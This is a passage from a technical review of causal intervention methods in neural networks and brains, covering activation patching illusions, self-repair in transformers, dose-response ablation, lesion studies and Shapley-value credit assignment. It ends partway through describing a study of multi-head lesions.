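The simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which always equals x. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no influence on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second could influence the output but is always 0, so it is *dormant*. Only the third carries x to the output. We can run the network on 3 and replace parts of its hidden state with the corresponding parts from a run on 7.

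| What the researcher copies from the run on 7 | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First value | (7, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Second value | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Third value | (3, 0, 7) | 7 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second | (5, 2, 3) | 7 |

In the last row, the difference between 3 and 7 in the disconnected value shifts the state along the mixed direction, which changes the dormant value from 0 to 2. The output changes exactly as it would if the researcher had found the signal, although neither of the mixed values carries the signal to the output in the intact network.

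Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They trained a direction in the neurons of one MLP block so that copying it would make the model act as if two names in the sentence had swapped places. Copying the direction cut the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7 percent, but copying the block's entire activation raised it by 8 percent. The block has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the neuron space cannot affect anything downstream. When they removed the part of the direction in this disconnected space, the effect shrank to 13.5 percent. Under the equivalent test, the effect of a direction they found in the residual stream fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent.

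Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply, arguing that even intuitive, desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. In the original paper, Makelov and colleagues concede a related point, that which direction counts as "illusory" in the three-value network depends on the axes the researcher chooses. After a rotation, the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal. But they argue that a similar rotation in a real transformer would have to mix neurons in an MLP block with activations elsewhere in the model.

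Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. They prove that the effects of copying an activation's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying all of it. In the GPT-2 example, the rest of the MLP activation must therefore have an effect of about −55 percent, since 46.7 − 55 is roughly −8. This agrees with another description Makelov and colleagues give of their result, in which the block contains two signals that normally cancel out and the intervention changes only one. Makelov and colleagues doubt that the model uses such pairs, because their results imply that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would contain one.

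According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, most of the excess comes from how researchers train the direction. A common training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so training finds a direction whose effect the rest of the activation would normally offset. In one small model judging film reviews, copying a direction trained this way moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. When they changed only the objective, so that the target was the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across 14 models. Copying the entire activation at the same place is therefore a useful reference.

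Steering vectors made by subtracting average activations have less of this problem, because no training pushes them toward a larger effect. But a researcher who tries every layer and keeps the most effective vector reintroduces some of that pressure. Any vector can also activate a dormant route if it pushes activations outside their normal range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behavior under an intervention. Such pathways can be harmless but can also undermine claims about how the intact model works.

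Silencing brain cells can have a similar effect. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (Denny, Lebois and Ramirez, 2017) describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues on mice that had learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. The researchers silenced hippocampal cells that had been active there, and the preference disappeared. But this also activated other cells that had been quiet, which formed a new map of the place. The lost preference therefore does not show that silencing alone removed the memory. Similarly, an intervention that suppresses a model's behavior might work by activating something that opposes that behavior.

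### Random and matched controls

The usual control for additive steering is a random vector of the same norm, added at the same layer. If it lowers the behavior as much as the chosen vector does, the effect is not specific to the chosen direction, at least at that steering strength.

Ablating a random direction is often too weak a control for directional ablation. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, an activation of length 100 has a typical component of about 100/√4,096, or 1.6, along a random direction. If its component along the chosen direction is 20, ablating that direction moves the activation about 13 times as far as ablating a random one. A fairer control moves the activation by 20 units along a random direction.

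Heads and neurons need controls matched in other ways, such as layer and output size. A late layer may affect the model's output more than an early one, and ablating a head with a large output usually does more damage than ablating one with a small output. Rodríguez and colleagues selected heads for their contribution to a model's representation of harm, then compared them with random heads matched for layer and size of contribution. In 6 of 28 comparisons in dense models, which use all their weights on every token, ablating the random heads reduced the representation of harm more than ablating the selected heads did. Without this control, they might have concluded that all 28 selected sets detect harm.

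All six failures occurred in tests with 4 heads, and none in tests with 16. Chance affects results more when sets are small, and Rodríguez and colleagues used only one random set for each comparison. Drawing many would show how much the effects of matched sets vary. In the same study, selected neurons had larger effects than their matched controls in every dense-model comparison, so a selection can pass this kind of test.

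Neuroscientists also use controls of this kind. Denny and colleagues describe a study in which researchers biased certain amygdala cells to take part in a fear memory. Destroying those cells abolished the memory, while destroying the same number of random amygdala cells did not.

### Unrelated tasks and fluency

Matched controls show whether a component matters more than similar ones, but not whether it matters only for the behavior being studied. To test that, researchers also measure performance on unrelated tasks and fluency on ordinary text. They often measure fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A model that assigns equal probability to every token has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary.

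Cui and colleagues looked for weights in multilingual models that help predict brain activity in people listening to a story. When they set to zero the top 1 percent of the weights that seemed important across languages, the models' ability to predict brain activity fell by about 60 percent. Their controls included a random ablation, but in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the lesion also raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. This is far worse than guessing uniformly among the roughly 150,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, which would give a perplexity of about 150,000. The weights are clearly essential to the model, but we can learn little from such general damage about what they contribute to predicting brain activity.

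An intervention can pass these checks and still mislead. HVC is specialized for song, so a bird with a silenced Nif might do well on every task except singing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that Nif stores the song. Similarly, silencing a model component that only keeps a refusal circuit within its working range could stop refusals while leaving arithmetic, translation and fluency intact. The researcher could then mistake the component for the source of the refusals. To catch this error, the researcher would have to replace the component's output with a suitable constant and see whether the refusals return.

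## Compensation within a single forward pass

A silenced component can also look less important than it is. This happens when later components offset part of the damage while the model is still computing the same token. Each token comes from one forward pass, a single run of the model from its input to its next prediction. With the weights frozen, the offset has to come from components that were already in place downstream. (Recovery over many tokens works differently.)

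The name for this offset, self-repair, suggests a system that notices damage and responds to it. At least four different things can produce it, and most of them involve no such response:

- A backup contributes little or nothing in the intact model and switches on when another component goes silent.
- A parallel route is already active in the intact model and can produce some or all of the behavior alone.
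- A counterweight opposes the component in the intact model. When the component goes silent, the counterweight has less to oppose.
- Normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, amplifies whatever the ablation left behind.

### Direct and total effect

Measuring self-repair requires two quantities, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes from causal inference. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the model's output when every later component recomputes from the altered input. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its value from the intact run, so that only the silenced component's own output is missing.

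The direct effect is easy to compute because the final residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs. If the normalization scale stays fixed, the logit of any token is also a sum, with one term for each component. A head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit this way has a direct effect of 0.5, regardless of its effects through later layers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

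self-repair = change in the logit − change in the silenced head's direct effect

Suppose silencing that head takes its direct effect from 0.5 to 0, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the result would be −0.3, meaning that later components did worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, which includes the off-target disturbance that can make a component look more important than it is.

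The formula gives a net figure, so a result of 0.3 could combine 0.5 of repair with 0.2 of breakage. The formula suits late components better than early ones. McGrath and colleagues found that silencing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects, since early layers work mainly through later ones.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues observed self-repair while tracing how GPT-2 Small picks "Mary" over "John" in their test sentences. They found three "name mover" heads that attend to "Mary" (read from its vector) and copy it to the output. As a check, they silenced all three heads at once, and the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5 percent.

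After ablating the name movers, Wang and colleagues searched again for heads with a direct effect on the answer. They called the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two tended to copy the wrong name. Wang and colleagues chose the heads for what they did after the ablation, so the label "backup" does not show that they were inactive before it.

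Some components that seem to compensate for an ablation may be closer to a parallel route. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits that gives the right answer if either one works. Silencing one circuit does not change the answer, but this is because both were already active, not because one responds to the loss of the other. Researchers usually have to ablate both circuits together to detect this arrangement.

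### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues also found two heads that lowered the logit of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what one of them, head 7 in layer 10 (L10H7), does, and found that its main function is not specific to names.

Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Attention head L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues tested this description on a large sample of web text by deleting everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

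Copy suppression leads to self-repair without any backup. The name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so L10H7 suppresses "Mary". Silencing the name movers weakens that prediction, so L10H7 suppresses it less. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's direct effect before and after silencing the three name movers. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, accounted for 39 percent of the total change.

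Backup heads accounted for much of the rest, through a different mechanism. The name movers' output makes L10H7 and L11H10 attend more to the name and the backup heads attend less to it. The name movers therefore suppress the backup heads in the intact model, and ablating the name movers removes that suppression. Rushing and Nanda report two observations that fit this account. Backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text without any ablation, and they also do so when they receive the residual stream as it is before the name movers add their output.

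It is still unclear what signal restrains the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues isolated the natural candidate, the part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary", and found that it had little influence on most backup heads.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. They applied resample ablation to one whole attention or MLP layer at a time.

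In one example from McGrath and colleagues, silencing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to raise the correct answer's logit more than it had before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many late MLP layers are counterweights in the same sense as L10H7. McGrath and colleagues found that these layers lower the logit of the model's top answer, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the answer is missing.

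After an ablation, later attention layers compensated for some of the lost logit, and later MLP layers reduced the answer's logit less than before. For ablations at middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70 percent of the loss. Attention accounted for a large part of the compensation after early ablations, but after an ablation at layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from the MLP layers.

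Wang and colleagues had guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly turns off parts of a network and so favors robustness. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout cannot be necessary. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would also favor robustness.

A toy network in the same paper shows a limit of deletion. The network adds x to the output of a second component. In one version, that component always returns −x, so the network always outputs 0. In the other, it returns 0 while x is intact and supplies the missing value when x is deleted. Deleting x doesn't change the output of either version, so the test can't distinguish a component that cancels x from a true backup.

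### Self-repair on ordinary text

A name-guessing task and a set of factual prompts might both be unusual cases, and silencing a whole layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda therefore silenced single attention heads in several model families, using up to a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of training text. For each head, they focused on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

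Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the logit of the correct answer rose after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism, and described two that contribute to it.

One is normalization. Before computing logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. An ablation usually shortens the stream and reduces S to a smaller value, S′. If no other component changes, then:

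change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

In a made-up case, the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21, so a 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half of the loss.

For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91 percent of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalization made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so it cannot by itself make the right answer the top prediction again, but it can distort any measure based on the size of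 logits. A researcher can prevent this by holding S at its original value during the ablation.

The other mechanism is a small set of opposing neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Silencing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda silenced one late head and found that, in more than 40 percent of cases, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Different neurons did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined, which is evidence against a dedicated repair unit.

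### Treating an ablation as a dose

All these studies silenced something and then looked for what changed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that a deletion is a single measurement, and its result can look the same whether a later component turned on abruptly or had been tracking its input all along. They used a range of doses instead.

They had models classify statements as true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and kept the pairs that the model classified correctly. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("True", "true" and so on) minus the average for the wrong answer's. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the paired statement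 cut the margin by 53 to 57 percent.

The dose λ describes where an intervention leaves the core. Let a be the core's activation on the current statement and a′ its activation on the partner statement. For any value v that the researcher gives the core:

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

At λ = +1 the core has its normal value. At λ = 0 it sits halfway between the two statements and carries no information about which is true. At λ = −1 it has the partner's value, so its signal is inverted.

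Ordinary ablations also have doses, though researchers do not choose them. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 8 on a true statement, 2 on the paired false statement, and 6 on average over all statements.

| Intervention | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Set to the midpoint, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap the two values | −1 | −1 |
| Mean ablation, 6 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
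| Zero ablation, 0 | −1.67 | +1.67 |

Zero ablation here not only removes the signal but also makes the neuron indicate "false" on every statement. Because zero is even further from the "true" value than 2 is, it indicates "false" more strongly than it ever did in the intact model. A researcher who tested only true statements would greatly overestimate the effect of losing the signal.

Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average, but its dose can be large when a pair's two activations are close together. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which other prompt supplies the value. If that prompt comes from a balanced set of true and false statements, the dose is about equally likely to be +1 or −1.

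### Measuring a component inside the altered model

To see how a later component responds, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another:

1. They set the core to dose λ on a statement and record the margin.
2. They set the core to the same dose on the partner statement and record the later component's activation there.
3. They return to the first run, insert that activation and record how far the margin falls.

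The fall in margin, written E(λ), is the component's contribution at that dose. It is positive when the component supports the right answer and negative when the component opposes it. Both margins come from a model with the core at the same dose, so the core's own contribution cancels out.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B, which promotes the word "wrong", shows the pattern. On true statements, its average contribution to the margin for the correct answer was −1.42 in the intact model and +0.47 with the core fully inverted. Gemma still judged the statements correctly at that dose, by an average margin of 1.55 in a sample of 50 pairs, and nearly a third of that margin came from this neuron.

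Across doses from +1 to −1, most responses came close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is its coupling to the core. Ahmad and colleagues fit separate values of "own" for true and false statements, with a shared slope. The component is a counterweight if the slope is negative and a relay if it is positive. A relay passes the core's signal on and weakens when the core does. Relays therefore cause the opposite error to counterweights, because silencing the core removes more than the core's direct effect.

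Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the core could influence, most of them single neurons. For 68, the slope was reliably different from zero, with 52 counterweights and 16 relays. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at +½ and −½. The lines predicted these results with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. (An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction.)

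This is good evidence against a sharp switch in most of these components, since a switch would produce a flat stretch and then a jump. It is weaker evidence that the relationship is exactly linear, because a slightly curved fit and interpolating between neighboring measurements both predicted the new results better than a straight line did.

Two other findings suggest that the couplings exist before any intervention. A slope tends to be larger in magnitude when the core's output vector aligns with the weights through which the later component reads the residual stream. Researchers can check this alignment without running the model, but they cannot tell the slope's sign from it. The strongest counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues checked responded the same way in versions of the models without instruction tuning.

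Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the cases they audited, which covered three of the four models. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's much larger figure, because deleting a component usually reduces the residual stream's norm, while swapping a value for its opposite does not necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say that their result does not apply to deletion.

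### Backup heads on the dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues also studied the task in which self-repair first appeared. They took two of Wang and colleagues' name movers in GPT-2 Small as the core and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

Five of the seven were heads that Wang and colleagues had called backups. They responded gradually as the name movers' signal weakened, rather than switching on like spare parts. Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative slope a counterweight, even if it supports the right answer in the intact model, so not all counterweights are opponents. One direction in Mistral-7B, with an "own" value of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, acts as a parallel route that grows stronger. By the fitted line, it contributes 0.219 in the intact model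 and 0.385 when the core is inverted.

L11H10 did not fit at first, because its response fell and then rose. It gets much of the core's signal through L10H7, which was also responding. When Ahmad and colleagues held L10H7 fixed along with the name movers, L11H10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled. One counterweight can therefore hide the response of another downstream of it.

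The evidence is still narrow, covering one true-or-false task, read at a single token, and one circuit in a small, old model. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions for the first task because they promote or suppress words like "true" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is little evidence about the models as a whole. Beyond full inversion, most responses level off and the relationship is no longer linear. The results also don't rule out a real backup elsewhere that has no coupling in the intact model and responds suddenly to ablation. The paper's title is broader than its experiments support. They show that self-repair *can* consist of standing opposition, and that it mostly does in the components tested.

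### What a small effect means in steering

Suppose a core contributes 5λ to some behavior and a counterweight contributes 1 − 3λ. In the intact model, λ is 1, so the core contributes 5 and the counterweight −2, for a total of 3. Suppressing the core to λ = 0 removes its 5 but raises the counterweight from −2 to 1, which offsets 3 of the loss. The total therefore falls by only 2, even though no new component has been recruited. If the researcher held the counterweight at −2 while suppressing the core, the total would fall to −2, a loss of the full 5.

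A small effect of suppression therefore does not show that the target was unimportant, or that the model was already producing the surviving behavior another way. In this example, the remaining behavior comes from a component that counteracted it before the target was suppressed.

A sweep over several strengths gives more information than one deletion. The table compares the core and counterweight above with two invented alternatives that lose the same amount at λ = 0. In the first, the core contributes 5λ, the rest of the model a constant −2, and a backup adds 3 when λ is 0.25 or lower. In the second, one route supplies 3λ, a parallel route supplies 1, and the output is the larger of the two.

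| λ | Counterweight | Backup | Parallel route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who compared only the first and last rows could not tell the backup, the parallel route and the counterweight apart. In the full sweep, the backup produces a sudden recovery and the parallel route produces a floor. The counterweight produces a straight line, but so would a weak core that contributes 2λ alongside a constant 1, with no compensation. To separate those two cases, the researcher has to measure something inside the model, either the core's direct effect, which would be 5 with the counterweight and 2 with the weak core, or the response of later components at each dose.

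The strengths in the sweep also need a meaningful unit. Additive steering moves every activation the same distance, but the resulting dose can vary widely between prompts. Subtracting 3 from a core value of 8 whose partner value is 2 gives λ = 0, while subtracting 3 from a core value of 6 whose partner value is 4 gives λ = −2, well past full inversion. Directional ablation has the same problem as zero ablation, since zero may lie far from the midpoint between prompts that elicit the behavior and matched prompts that do not. A researcher who measured both sets of activations first would know which dose each prompt received.

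Ahmad and colleagues pushed the core in Gemma from +1 to −1, −3, −5 and −7, and the margin on true statements fell by less at each step, by 2.85, 2.38, 1.09 and 0.54. In Llama-3-8B, where the counterweights were much weaker, the drops grew slightly instead, from 2.07 to 2.70. Growing compensation would explain the difference. But the doses beyond −1 lie outside the core's natural range, where other disturbances could also flatten the curve, so the part of a sweep between +1 and −1 deserves the most weight.

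It is unknown whether refusal works this way. Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that some of the refusals remaining after directional ablation could come from counterweights that the ablation released. A researcher could test this by pairing harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones, setting the activation along the refusal direction to several values between those of each pair, and checking whether the components that support the remaining refusals had opposed refusal in the intact model.

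## Why one lesion at a time can mislead

Sweeping the dose of one component can reveal that other components offset its loss, but not how much of the behavior would remain without them. Measuring that requires lesioning several components together. A second lesion can also restore a behavior that the first one abolished.

### Redundancy and degeneracy

*Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* uses the example of lifting a cup to distinguish two ideas that researchers often confuse. Degeneracy means that different parts can produce the same behavior, so someone who injures one hand can still lift the cup with the other. Redundancy means using more parts than a job requires, such as lifting a light cup with both hands.

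*Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms* describes another example of degeneracy, reading aloud. A reader can recognize a written word as a whole or work out its sound from its spelling, and someone who loses the first ability can fall back on the second. But sounding words out works only when the spelling is regular, so a test would need to include words like "yacht", not just "cat" and "ship", to reveal the loss.

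Language models can show both redundancy and degeneracy. Two attention heads that copy the same name to the output are redundant if one would be enough. A model that can state a country's capital either from memory or by copying it from earlier in the prompt is degenerate, and deleting the capital from the prompt leaves it with only memory.

Lesioning one circuit at a time can miss its role when another circuit can do the same job. Wang and colleagues imagined two identical circuits, where silencing either one changes nothing. Degeneracy, where different systems can support the same behavior, also hides regions in studies of many patients. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* explains that the same damage may cause a symptom only in people who relied on the damaged system. Genon and colleagues note that some behaviors may have no brain area that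 is both necessary and sufficient for them.

### Two structures that move the eyes

The best-known example in animals involves saccades, the fast jumps the eyes make from one point to another. Electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, triggers a saccade almost at once. Both structures connect directly to the brainstem circuits that drive saccades.

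Funahashi (2014), in *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex*, describes experiments in which Schiller and colleagues removed these structures from monkeys. Monkeys without a frontal eye field temporarily neglected the opposite side of their visual field and made fewer saccades toward targets there. Monkeys that lost both structures could no longer make saccades toward visual targets, and they recovered little. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reports that removing only the superior colliculus also causes a temporary deficit. Someone who tested the animals months after single lesions might therefore conclude that neither structure matters much for saccades.

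Wurtz reports a similar result for the superior colliculus and the primary visual cortex. Monkeys without the colliculus could still detect spots of light, and monkeys without the visual cortex regained that ability. Monkeys that lost both were completely blind in the part of the visual field that both lesions affected.

Reversible lesions suggest that a healthy monkey does not have two independent routes for saccades. Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment in which researchers silenced the superior colliculus with lidocaine, a local anesthetic, and then stimulated the frontal eye field. In about half of the cases they could not evoke a saccade, and in the rest the eyes landed less consistently than normal. *Dynamic control of eye-head gaze shifts by a spiking neural network model* notes that large injections of muscimol into both colliculi abolished visually triggered saccades, whereas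 saccades after permanent loss and a long recovery are accurate but slower. The frontal eye field may therefore need time to take over, although the sudden loss of the colliculus could also have disturbed circuits further along.

A frozen language model cannot recover from a lesion as a brain can. So if silencing either of two components alone has no effect on a behavior, but silencing both abolishes it, the model could already produce the behavior with only one of them.

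### The Sprague effect

In 1966 James Sprague reported that a second brain lesion could reduce a deficit caused by the first. A cat with a large lesion of the right visual cortex stops responding to things on its left. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* describes how Sprague partly restored these responses by removing the left superior colliculus, or by cutting the bundle of fibers that joins the two colliculi.

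The first lesion leaves the right colliculus physically intact. This colliculus could still help the cat turn toward things on its left, but *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia* explains that damage to the visual cortex also impairs intact circuits in the same hemisphere. Sprague thought the left colliculus was inhibiting the right one, and that removing the left one let the right one work again.

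The part about inhibition seems to be right, but the inhibition came from elsewhere. *Seeing without a Scene* describes a later test with ibotenic acid, which disables neurons but spares the fibers that pass between them. Injecting it into the colliculus opposite the cortical lesion did not restore the cat's responses. Sprague's surgery had also cut fibers that start in the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, and pass through one colliculus on their way to inhibit the other. So the second lesion was misleading too, because it made the colliculus seem to be the source of inhibition that only passed through it.

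The Sprague effect shows that "losing X abolishes the behavior" does not imply "X produces the behavior". Sprague's cats recovered some of their responses while the visual cortex was still missing, so another circuit must have been able to produce them. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* quotes the neuroscientist Paul Grobstein, who concluded that lesions can prove that a circuit is adequate for a behavior but cannot prove that it is necessary. His conclusion is too strong if "necessary" only means that the behavior fails without the circuit under stated conditions, but it is a fair warning against assuming that the missing part produced the behavior.

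### Lesion inference in a simulated brain

Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, tested whether such cases are rare exceptions. They simulated damage to the network that links the thalamus and the cortex, using data on the brain's connections to work out where activity would decrease. In these simulations, every conventional kind of lesion inference, including double dissociation, readily led to functions being assigned to the wrong structures.

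Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) argue in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* that studying one lesion at a time can mislead because it treats the brain as a collection of independent processors. Comparing more regions or tasks does not help if researchers still lesion one region at a time. Zavaglia and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, researchers can infer each region's contribution correctly only by evaluating every combination of damaged and intact regions.

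Young and colleagues also tried a more formal method that takes connections into account. They tested it on a much simpler network that reproduced normal orienting, its loss after one lesion and its return after a second. In this network, lesions did reveal which structures contributed to which functions. Working this out required knowing the connections, but that knowledge alone was not enough. Since both networks were simulations, the results show that conventional inferences *can* fail, but not how often they do in patients.

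### Sharing credit between parts

Once a researcher has lesioned many combinations, the results still have to be turned into a contribution for each part. One way to do this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Let v(S) be the system's performance when the parts in the set S are intact and all others are lesioned. The contribution of part i to that set is:

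Δᵢ(S) = v(S with i added) − v(S)

The Shapley value of part i is the average of Δᵢ(S) over all possible orders of restoring the parts one by one, starting with every part lesioned. Here S is the set of parts restored before i.

Suppose two routes, A and B, are interchangeable, so performance is 1 if at least one is intact and 0 if neither is. Lesioning either route alone doesn't change performance, but lesioning both lowers it by 1. The routes can be restored in only two orders, A first or B first.

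| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Shapley values add up to the performance that the parts produce together. Interchangeable parts receive equal credit, and a part that never makes a difference receives none. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) notes that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that meets these three conditions and a fourth about combining games.

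But equal credit can hide a difference in how parts work together. Suppose that A and B are two stages of a single route, so performance is 1 only if both are intact. Each part again gets 1/2, since whichever one the researcher restores second adds 1. We can tell the two cases apart with an interaction score, which is the value of the pair minus the sum of each part's value when the other is lesioned.

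| | Either route is enough | Both stages are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of lesioning A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of lesioning B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of lesioning both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |

A negative score means that the parts overlap, and a positive one means that they achieve more together than separately.

### A network that plays Space Invaders

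In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single and joint lesions in a network of 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders. They were partly responding to the microprocessor study, in which lesioning each transistor in turn had explained little. An evolutionary algorithm had shaped the network's wiring, and the network stayed fixed during the experiments.

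Silencing one neuron at a time made two input neurons, labeled −1 and −9, seem the most important. Silencing neuron 0 did little. But when single connections were cut instead, the most harmful cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself.

| Lesion | Effect on play |
|---|---|
| Neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections | Little change |
| Connection from neuron 0 to itself | Most harmful of the single cuts |
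| Connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 | Little change |
| Both of these connections | Play restored |

Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input from neuron −4 excites it, and its self-connection inhibits it. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut only the self-connection, neuron 0 became so active that it outcompeted the neurons for other actions, and the player kept doing nothing. Cutting the input as well removed the excitation, so the network could play again. This recovery after a second lesion is a Sprague effect, and it occurred in a system with no plasticity.

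Fakhar and Hilgetag used joint lesions to estimate the value of neurons and connections, sampling 1,000 orders. Neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons. The self-connection had a high value, and the input from neuron −4 had a large negative one. In a separate analysis of pairs, these two connections had the strongest positive interaction.

Recording the network's activity would not have exposed the error in the single-lesion ranking. The single lesions that did the most harm also tended to change the correlations between neurons the most, so the two kinds of evidence seemed to support each other. The Shapley values had no such relationship with these changes.

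The joint ranking can also mislead. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace neuron 0's rank to its self-connection, but silencing the whole neuron also removes the effect of the harmful input, so it is unclear why the neuron itself ranks first. A Shapley value also averages over networks that are missing, on average, half of the other parts, and a part can be important in those damaged networks but unimportant in the intact one. In a language model, removing half of the heads would often produce nonsense, so many of the comparisons would be between two meaningless outputs.

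The network also played poorly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. A network that plays well might work quite differently.

The number of tests required is a further limit. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ combinations of intact and lesioned parts, which is 524,288 for 19 neurons and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small. Sampling 1,000 orders in which to lesion those heads would still require testing up to 144,000 differently lesioned models, each on many prompts. Zavaglia and colleagues consider sampling suitable for networks of up to about 100 parts.

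Researchers cannot choose which combinations of brain regions are damaged in patients. Zavaglia and colleagues studied 148 people with strokes and divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 256 possible combinations per hemisphere. They had fewer than 80 patients for each hemisphere, so they trained a machine learning model to predict the results for the missing combinations. The accuracy of the resulting Shapley values depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

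### Lesions of many attention heads

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes a study that lesioned sets of attention heads in 11 language models. The researchers asked the models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and looked for lesions that made the answers resemble the speech of people with aphasia. They had trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia and on garbled model output, which they called "model scrambles".

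For each model and task, they searched for three targets: any aphasia, Broca's aphasia and Wernicke's aphasia. The search had three steps:

1. Zero each head alone and rank the heads by the probability that the classifier gives to the target.
2. Zero the heads together, adding them in ranked order, until that probability exceeds 0.5.
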